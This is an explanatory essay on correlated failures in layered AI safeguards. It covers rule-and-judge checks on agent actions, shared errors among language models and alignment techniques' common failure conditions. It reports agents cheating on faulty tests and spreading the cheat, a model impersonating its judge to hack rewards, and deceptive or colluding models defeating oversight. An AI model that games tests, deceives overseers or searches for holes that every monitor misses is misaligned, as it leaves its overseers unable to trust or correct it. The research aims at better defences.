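The product p1 × p2 is the share of cases that both layers would miss if they were independent. The other term depends on ρ, the correlation between the two layers' misses. This is the ordinary correlation between two columns, one per layer, with a 1 for each case the layer misses and a 0 for each case it catches. It is zero if the layers are independent, positive if they tend to miss the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The two filters in the previous section, one for English and one for everything else, have a ρ of −1, so the formula gives 25% − 25% = 0.

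As in any stack, the joint miss rate can't exceed the better layer's miss rate, here the smaller of p1 and p2. In Gorbett and colleagues' example, error rates of 10% and 5% give a joint rate of 0.5% under independence and 5% at most. A layer that misses 10% of cases has to miss some that the 5% layer catches, so ρ can't exceed about 0.69 for this pair. At that value, the weaker layer catches nothing that the better one misses. When two layers' miss rates differ, a correlation that looks moderate may therefore be the worst possible.

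The table shows the joint miss rate of two equally good layers.

| ρ | Each misses 10% | Each misses 1% | Each misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% | 0.050% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Compared with independent failures, a correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate of two layers that each miss 10%, but multiplies it by 11 if they each miss 1%, and by about 100 if they each miss 0.1%. Dependence therefore matters most for very good layers, which are also the ones whose failure rates people are most tempted to multiply.

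Engineers who design redundant equipment usually use a different number, the beta factor (β), which is the probability that a failure in one channel comes from a common cause that also disables the others (Yang, 2026, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*). Suppose two identical shutdown systems each fail 1% of the time and β is 10%. The common cause disables both 0.1% of the time. Each also fails for its own reasons 0.9% of the time, so both fail this way 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.008% of the time, and the total is about 0.108%. Adding a third identical system exposed to the same cause would lower the total only to about 0.1%. If the systems were independent, adding a third would cut the total a hundredfold.

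When failures are rare and the layers are equally good, the beta factor β and the correlation ρ are almost equal. The beta factor is easier to reason about if an engineer can name the common cause, such as a shared power supply, but correlation is easier to measure if nobody knows why the layers fail together.

### Hard cases are enough

Layers can fail together even if they share nothing, because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) for programs that programmers working separately write to the same specification.

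Let θ be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. It is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones, and its average over all inputs is p, the failure rate of a typical program. Two programmers who work separately both fail on a given input with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all inputs gives

joint failure rate = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so that is the only situation in which separately written programs fail independently.

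Suppose 90% of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and half of all programs fail on each of the other 10%. A typical program then fails on 5% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.25% of inputs, but the true figure is 10% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%, ten times higher. This happens even though the programmers never met and didn't copy from the same book. In the hospital example, the short-staffed nights correspond to the hard inputs.

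Layers are less likely to fail together if they have trouble with different cases. If a second team used a method that had trouble with a different 10% of inputs, the two programs would never fail together, although each would still fail 5% of the time. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs developed by different methods and showed that this diversity lowers the chance of simultaneous failure.

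Hard cases cause more failures when the layers decide by majority vote. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a majority vote of three gets it wrong 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single program. An extra layer can't raise the miss rate when any one layer can stop the harm. Someone who replaces one AI judge with a panel of three should therefore check whether the panel decides by majority or whether one objection is enough.

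### Twenty-seven programs

In the 1980s, engineers were already using pairs of separately written programs in an Airbus and on the Swedish railways, and some proposed them for nuclear reactors. The usual calculation assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, put that assumption to a test. (Leveson is the same engineer who later criticized Reason's cheese model.)

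Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from one specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had gone through several million tests.

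Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 126 cases in which two or more programs failed together, but there were 1,255. Three or more would fail together in less than one case in a million, but this happened in 704 cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Each program was right more than 99.9% of the time, and their authors had never met, but using the Irvine program as a backup for the Virginia one would have given no protection.

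Some of the shared mistakes were conceptual. The program has to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees or the angle at an end point is zero. More than one student handled the zero case but forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times because of this. A second failed 37 times, each time on an input that the first had also failed on.

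Hard inputs would explain this pattern, but Knight and Leveson suggest it could also arise because compilers and routine tests catch the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leave mostly the ones everybody makes. If that also happens with AI safeguards, improving each layer separately could make the remaining misses more correlated.

The experiment covered a single problem, and the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines). Most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced one's program shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other applications, and that redundancy could still be useful, though less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently. Supporters of the method still criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the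 pair accused some of them of misdescribing it.

### Rules and judges for AI agents

Yang asked the same question about the checks that companies place between an AI agent and its tools. An agent with the right access can delete a production database in one step, so many companies screen each action before it runs. They often use a set of fixed rules followed by one or more AI judges, which are language models that read the proposed action and decide whether to allow it.

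Yang used 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. The rule layer comes from Yang's own software, AgentTrust, and has 174 rules, each looking for a pattern in the text of the action. The four judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Every layer judged every action, so Yang could count the shared misses directly.

| Pair | Misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | ρ | Equivalent layers |
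|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | −0.02 | 2.1 |

The last column answers the question of how many independent layers would do as well as the pair. If n independent layers each miss a share g of cases, together they miss g^n. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate and solving for n gives

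n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges, g is 0.105, and ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3. The second judge is therefore worth about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) is about 2.1. A value above 2 means that the pair missed slightly fewer cases than independence predicts, here seven instead of eight, which is well within chance. The 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 2.5 for this pair and from 1.2 to 1.5 for the two judges.

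Any two judges together were worth between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, while the rules combined with any one judge were worth between 1.8 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang later added a judge from DeepSeek, and pairing it with GPT-5.5 gave only 1.26 layers.

These ranges cover two ways of counting the actions that a layer sent to a human for review instead of blocking or allowing them. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It misses 1.4% of them if reviews count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The choice also affects which stack looks best. With reviews counted as misses, all four judges together missed 19 cases, while the rules with a single judge missed between 7 and 14, so adding one cheap set of rules to a judge helped more than adding three more judges. With reviews counted as catches, the four judges missed only 5, and the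 rules with a single judge missed between 2 and 10. The figures that count reviews as misses are the right ones for companies that have nobody available to review the actions.

Yang also found that a layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting reviews as misses. But the pack caught none of the dangerous actions that a stack of three judges had missed, because nearly all its new catches were actions that every judge already caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, yet it caught a few that three judges had missed.

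The main limit on these results is that no adversary adapted to the layers. Yang's test actions were fixed in advance, but someone who knows the 174 rules can write an action that matches none of them. Yang warns against treating a value near 2 as protection from an attacker who looks for the cases that every layer misses. An earlier study that Yang describes used an adaptive attacker against seven defences built around a single model, and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.75 in all fifteen pairs it could measure. None of those defences was a set of handwritten rules, so nobody has yet tested whether the correlation between rules and judges stays low under an adaptive attack.

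There are also reasons to doubt that the figure of 2.1 applies to ordinary use. The cases came from three collections, and developers had tuned or patched the rules on two of them. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions on those two and 53% on the third, which covers cloud systems the rules weren't written for. On the largest collection alone, the rules with one judge were worth 1.7 to 1.8 layers, which may be a safer estimate for a company whose agents do one kind of work. Yang then tested the layers on a set of risky commands from another team. Every layer missed most of them, and the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The results also failed a formal test for independence, whose limits Yang had set in advance. Yang detected no correlation between rules and judges overall, but the data don't rule one out.

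### Mistakes that many models share

Yang's result for judges fits earlier evidence that language models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even if they came from different companies. When both were wrong, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

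This measure covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it doesn't give a joint miss rate. It matters most when one model grades another's answers, because a judge that made the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after correcting for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement expected by chance, and also take into account which wrong answers the models favour and how confidently. They sorted 130 models into groups by ability and compared models from different developers within each group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more capable groups.

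Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of others, and the judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. For example, one large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% against 41%. The bias remained after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged.

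Both papers tested models that are now old, mostly on multiple-choice questions. The trend they found gives no reason to expect newer judges to be more independent, and Yang's judges, which are newer, also overlapped heavily.

It is less clear why models share mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that their measure was only slightly higher for hard questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main reason for the trend. Yang estimated that hard cases accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess overlap, depending on the method. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, since different training data might fix shared habits but wouldn't make a hard case easy. The joint miss rate is enough to estimate how much a stack lets through, whatever the cause.

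*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the 568 questions were about real events, and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The correlation therefore overstates how much the models' errors have in common beyond the effect of such surprises.

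### Mixing model families

An obvious way to make two layers less likely to fail together is to take the second from a different family of models. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) from five families. They had pairs of models judge the same statements and counted how often both accepted a false one. They read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

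With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false statements that both members of a pair accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared mistakes rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula at the start of this section explains how this can happen. Only about half of the shared mistakes came from the correlation term. The other half came from p1 × p2, which mixing families does not reduce. In a fairer comparison, limited to families with more than one model, the correlation term fell from 4.9% to 3.8% with the first type of probe, while the product rose from 4.9% to 5.1%, for a net gain of about one percentage point. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer who measured a few candidate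 pairs could gain much more than one who only chose a model from a different family.

Pairs of probes shared fewer mistakes than pairs of written answers, 9% against 13%, because the probes were right more often. Their errors were no less correlated. Gorbett and colleagues didn't pair a probe with a written answer, which would have been closer to Yang's combination of two mechanisms.

An evaluator can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. For example, the evaluator can ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they share a mistake. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the number of shared mistakes. The true number can be much higher, because the check can't distinguish two models that confidently get both questions backwards from two models that are right.

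### When contact creates the dependence

The layers discussed so far work without access to each other's output. But AI agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's output, which can make their failures dependent even if they would have failed independently when working separately.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of those that could open a shared record of their teammates' work, 94% cheated when the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% cheated when it contained only honest work.

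Suppose a company relies on two such agents and assumes that at least one will be honest. If the agents work separately, both would cheat about 0.5% of the time (0.07 × 0.07). If the second agent sees the first one's work whenever the first cheats and gets away with it, both would cheat about 6.6% of the time (0.07 × 0.94). Testing each agent alone would not reveal this difference.

Rejecting cheats didn't fully prevent cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated anyway. One reason may be that the cheats showed agents how to pass a faulty test that no honest solution could pass, as well as suggesting that cheating was allowed. A reviewer that stops a harmful action should therefore also hide it from the other agents. Replacing an agent with a new one that had only the previous agent's notes also helped.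 Of the new agents, 39% cheated on the next problem, close to the 32% among agents with no exposure to cheats.

The effect also appeared in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled "accepted". Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated when there was one honest warning, and 2 when there were two.

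The results come from one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The agents were doing the work, not supervising it, so we can only guess whether monitors copy each other's mistakes in the same way. The possibility that they do is reason enough not to show one monitor another's verdict before it has reached its own.

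Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether contact between agents causes bad behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread among agents through a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may already have been behaving worse than the rest.

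### Choosing and measuring a stack

Yang recommends choosing layers that work by different mechanisms and then measuring the assembled stack. In practice, this could go as follows.

1. For each candidate layer, write down what it reads and how it decides. Two language models that read the same text and answer the same question are close relatives, whichever companies made them. A fixed rule, a limit on what the agent can access and a language model are more likely to find different cases hard, although Yang's evidence covers only rules that match text.

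2. Collect dangerous cases that nobody used to build or tune any of the layers, from the kind of work the system will really do. Run every layer on every case without showing it the others' verdicts. Decide beforehand whether sending a case to a human counts as a catch. Record which version of each model answered, too. Yang asked for one version of Claude Opus and got an older one in 50 of 112 batches, usually with no other sign of the change.

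3. Count the cases that all the layers miss, and compare the result with the product of their miss rates and with the miss rate of the best layer. Choose additions by what they catch that the others don't. Suppose the existing layer misses 100 of 1,000 cases. Candidate B also misses 100, and 50 of these are the same ones. Candidate C misses 300, but only 30 of them are the same. C is much worse alone, but it brings the stack down to 30 misses, while B leaves 50. Before choosing C, check how many harmless actions each candidate would block.

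4. Give the uncertainty along with the result. Seven shared misses in 560 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%, and even zero would only show that the rate is probably below about 0.5%. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. If a company claims that its stack misses one dangerous case in a million, it would need about three million test cases without a single shared miss to support this at 95% confidence.

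5. Measure again whenever a model, a prompt or the work itself changes. In Yang's data, what the records list as the same version of Claude Sonnet raised 6 false alarms on 379 harmless actions under one set-up and 76 under another. If anyone might attack the system, also have skilled testers attack all the layers at once, and use their success rate instead of the rate from the fixed cases.

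## Checking which failure conditions alignment techniques share

Researchers can count the misses that safeguards share only if the safeguards already exist and someone can collect cases to test them on. Several alignment techniques are still proposals, and nobody has a collection of cases in which a highly capable AI caused a catastrophe. In a paper that first appeared in October 2025, Dung and Mai therefore compare techniques by argument. They judge which of seven failure conditions threaten which of seven techniques. A failure condition is a circumstance in which a technique has a real chance of not providing safety.

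The techniques are:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the kind they prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of those people with an AI that follows written rules.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels to train a stronger model, in the hope that it will end up better than its supervisor.
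- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering finds the patterns of activity inside a model that go with a concept such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, developers train a stronger AI on the combined result, and the cycle repeats.

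The conditions are:

- Safety tax: developers can't or won't pay what the technique costs, usually in lost performance.
- Capability growth: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models start pretending to share their developers' goals early in training.
- Collusion: AIs that are supposed to check each other cooperate against their developers.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
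- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Dangerous generalization: a model that behaves well in alignment training behaves dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that the condition threatens the technique.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability growth | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalization |
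|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

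### Reading the table as a stack

RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have identical rows. RLHF differs only under collusion, because its feedback comes from people. The five conditions that threaten RLHF also threaten the other two techniques, so a developer who adds both techniques to RLHF is still exposed to all five.

Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, dangerous generalization, and Dung and Mai recommend much more research on combining them. Dangerous generalization threatens every technique except Scientist AI, so it can make the other six fail even when they are all used together.

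The paper's text doesn't always match this table. Dung and Mai write that the AIs working on different subtasks in iterated amplification may be deceptive or collude, but the table has "no" for both. They call capability growth a failure condition of Scientist AI, because a capable enough system might develop goals by itself or do harm without having any, but the table has "unclear". The text is probably the better guide in both cases because it gives reasons. Their discussion also implies that dangerous generalization doesn't threaten representation engineering. The table is more convincing here, because they explain earlier that training on a model's internal signs of deception may teach it to deceive better.

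A made-up example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose each condition has an independent 20% chance of holding and, when it holds, defeats every technique it threatens. "Unclear" counts as "no".

| Stack | Conditions that defeat it alone | Fails, by the table | Fails, by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 5 | 67% | 67% |
| RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong | 5 | 67% | 67% |
| Representation engineering | 2 | 36% | 36% |
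| Debate and representation engineering | 1 | 29% | 29% |
| All except Scientist AI | 1 | 22% | 29% |
| Representation engineering and Scientist AI | 0 | 7% | 13% |

The last pair still fails when a condition that defeats one technique holds at the same time as a condition that defeats the other. According to the text, both conditions that defeat representation engineering also defeat iterated amplification, so adding iterated amplification to representation engineering gives no extra protection. The six-technique stack therefore does no better than debate and representation engineering alone.

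The safety tax also differs from the other conditions because it can stop a developer from using a technique at all. The taxes of stacked techniques add up, so a technique with a low tax can't make up for one with a high tax. A company that won't accept the tax of Scientist AI is left with representation engineering, which fails 36% of the time in this example. The pair may be hard to build anyway, because Scientist AI needs a new kind of training. Scientist AI could instead guard a separate, conventionally trained model, but then the two might collude.

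### What the marks can't show

The 20% figures are invented because Dung and Mai give no probabilities. Their marks are their own judgements, from an analysis they call highly exploratory, and a slight weakness gets the same "yes" as a fatal one. Dung and Mai also leave out monitors and other safeguards around a model, as well as conditions specific to one technique, such as whether a judge of debates finds truths more persuasive than falsehoods.

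The number of shared conditions depends partly on how someone divides them up. Emergent misalignment, for example, can be a case of dangerous generalization, so a technique exposed to both conditions may be marked twice for one problem. In one example, from *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but to 25% when the prompt told it to write its answer as Python code.

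Two techniques exposed to the same condition may also fail in different cases. RLAIF and debate share five conditions, including hard evaluation, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that they behave differently under the same weak judge. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. Under RLAIF, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Under debate, where a second copy of the model criticized each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

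In early debate runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long criticisms. Both techniques are therefore exposed to a weak judge, but debate failed in its own way, so a stack could still benefit from having both.

### Marks that later evidence changes

The "unclear" rating for debate's safety tax still seems right after the same experiment. Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model trained with debate, and now there is one. But debate training was less efficient than RLAIF, because it needed more steps and used only half of each batch to train the model to solve problems. It was practical partly because the judge was an AI, which may not always be an option. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that in most settings debate did not give weaker AI judges gains comparable to people's,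 and that it sometimes made them less accurate.

Debate's "no" under deception matters more, because the case for the recommended pair depends heavily on it. Dung and Mai base this mark on formal results showing that honest strategies can succeed in a debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) add that debate training can limit how often a model misbehaves only if the model doesn't deliberately underperform in training. A deceptive model might do so, for instance by never using a good counterargument that it wants to keep from people, and they don't yet know how to rule this out. If deception does defeat debate, then debate fails under every condition that defeats representation engineering. Adding it wouldn't lower the failure rate, and the pair would fail 36% of the time in the example instead of 29%.

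Representation engineering's favourable ratings also look less secure than they did. Dung and Mai saw no evidence that it greatly reduces performance. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of controlling two small Gemma models, including steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs. No steering method controlled the models better than a prompt without causing more side effects on abilities such as fluency and reasoning. Stronger steering generally made the side effects worse.

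Capability growth may also cause steering to fail. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics. Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself and gave a better answer in 3.8% of cases, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. Instructing the 70B model to get back on track after any digression raised its rate to 14.8%. The researchers can't tell whether size is the cause, and 3.8% is low, but a model that resists steering towards irrelevant topics might also resist steering meant to keep it safe.

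The evidence on emergent misalignment is more favourable. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that using persona vectors, which are internal patterns linked to traits such as malice, reduced it by about 95%. The method adds the bad pattern during training so that the model has less need to acquire it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the bad persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%. They did only one training run per condition, but the result suggests that the intuitive steering direction may be wrong.

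The condition may also be rarer than the table suggests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had learned the task, so stopping training early could prevent it. However, both models were among the largest.

Scientist AI is still a proposal, but it now has a formal safety argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove under stated assumptions that

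P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

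This supports Scientist AI's "no" under deception, but the proof covers only one predictor at a time, so collusion remains unclear. The wider case for the design also assumes that the predictor can learn to separate what is true from what people claim in fields such as mathematics, where some facts are proven, and extend that distinction to fields where almost all the data are claims. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a premise that needs testing. Scientist AI therefore also depends on a kind of generalization, and its "no" in the last column, the only one there, should probably be "unclear".

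### An adversary who makes the holes line up

Some critics think correlation is beside the point. Accidents depend on how often failures coincide by chance, but an intelligent adversary can bring separate failures about together. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), an essay in favour of stacking techniques, concedes that a powerful misaligned AI might break them all at once. It replies that the AI won't know exactly which defences it faces and can't find out without risking an alarm, and that some safeguards limit how well it can search. (The essay gives the probability of doom as (1 − p(failure))^N, but that is the chance that none of the N safeguards fails. The chance that they all fail is p(failure)^N.)

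The objection is right if the adversary can search freely and the holes overlap anywhere, but it is weaker if a failed attempt can end the search. In the agent checks from the previous section, 5.2% of dangerous actions got past both of two AI judges, while 1.25% (7 of 560) got past both a set of rules and one judge. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of ending the search, someone who tries such actions at random eventually gets past the two judges 35% of the time, but past the rules and the judge only 11% of the time. A skilled attacker would do better against both pairs. The essay's point about secrecy also offers little reassurance if the AI has read its developer's published safety plans.

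Most of the techniques in the table act during training. Pope and Shah point out that there is usually no hostile model yet at that stage, but that a failure can create one. The overlap between the techniques' failures therefore affects how often hostile models appear, so it should matter even to someone who believes that no monitor could contain one.

Early deception is the main exception, because a model that is already hostile during training can work against several techniques at once. The table lists three techniques that deception doesn't threaten. The paper's text contradicts this for iterated amplification, and Buhl and colleagues give reason to doubt it for debate. That leaves Scientist AI, which nobody has yet shown to be competitive with ordinary models.

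## Deciding between a stronger part and another layer

Someone with money for one more safety measure can strengthen an existing component or add a new layer. The better choice depends first on how the components fit together.

A chain of two independent components that hold with probability 90% and 60% succeeds 54% of the time. Halving the weaker component's failure rate, from 40% to 20%, raises this to 72%, while halving the stronger one's, from 10% to 5%, raises it only to 57%. If the same two components are layers in a stack, harm gets through 10% × 40% = 4% of the time, and halving either failure rate cuts this to 2%.

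One halving may cost far more than another, though. Taking one percentage point off the failure rate of the 40% layer lowers the stack's failure rate by 0.1 points, while taking a point off the 10% layer lowers it by 0.4 points. If a point costs the same in both layers, the money should go to the layer that is already better. In the chain, it should go to the worse component, where taking off a point lowers the chain's failure rate by 0.9 points instead of 0.6.

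### When to remove a common cause

If a common cause also defeats every layer 2% of the time, the stack fails 2% + 98% × 4% = 5.9% of the time. A third layer with a 40% failure rate lowers this to 3.6%, but adding more layers can't lower it below 2%.

| Layers | Stack fails | Saved by one more 40% layer | Saved by removing the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 5.92% | 2.35 points | 1.92 points |
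| The same, plus one 40% layer | 3.57% | 0.94 points | 1.97 points |
| The same, plus two 40% layers | 2.63% | 0.38 points | 1.99 points |

If the two measures cost the same, the third layer is the better first purchase, and removing the common cause is clearly the better second one. More generally, let s be the probability of the common cause, q the chance that all the existing layers fail for unrelated reasons, and r the new layer's failure rate. At equal cost, removing the common cause is better when

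s × (1 − q) > (1 − s) × q × (1 − r)

With s at 2% and r at 40%, the switch comes when q falls below about 3.3%. The better the layers already are, the more likely the next dollar is better spent on whatever they share. Jones (2025), in the NASA presentation *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, says that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures but most of the complete failures of highly redundant systems.

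A common cause of failure can be cheap to remove once identified. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its two guidance computers ran the same software, produced a number too big for the system to handle, and shut down within milliseconds of each other. A third identical computer would have shut down too, whereas correcting the software would have saved the rocket. On a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, the same maintenance staff left the seals out of the oil lines of all three engines. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across oceans have to use different people for the same job on each engine, which costs much less than adding another engine.

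Yang found that a layer's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it adds. Anyone choosing between a stronger part and another layer therefore needs figures for how often the layers fail together.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply this kind of reasoning to the largest possible harm. Their model has three layers. Prevention keeps catastrophes from happening, response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to recover from it. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is

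p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that the global catastrophe then kills everyone or prevents a long-term recovery. Since g and e are conditional on the earlier failures, the formula holds even if the layers are not independent.

If c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 2%, then p is 0.1%, and halving any one of the three factors halves p. Taking one percentage point off e also cuts p by half, but taking one point off c cuts it by a tenth, and taking one off g cuts it by a fiftieth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor the available money can halve the most times. A factor close to 100% is usually a bad candidate. If a large asteroid causes a catastrophe at all, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing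 food supplies rather than on response.

Their case for spreading money across the three factors assumes diminishing returns and a large enough budget. Suppose the first halving of c costs $1 million, the first halving of g costs $3 million and the first halving of e costs $4 million, and each further halving of the same factor costs twice as much as the last. Someone with $3 million should spend it all on prevention, which buys two halvings of c. Someone with $14 million can buy three halvings of c and one each of g and e, which cuts the risk to 1/32 of its original level. Getting the same reduction from prevention alone would cost $31 million.

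The model leaves out how to divide money between different risks and how work on one layer affects another. For example, travel restrictions that slow a pandemic might also slow research on a treatment. The model also counts only extinction. Prevention also averts catastrophes that would kill millions without causing extinction, so anyone who cares about those too should lean towards prevention.

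Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss conditions that weaken several layers at once, such as regional wars that make countries less willing to cooperate. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation, in which two planes collided on a runway. An attack on another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, and the congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Reducing such a condition is like removing the common cause in the table above.

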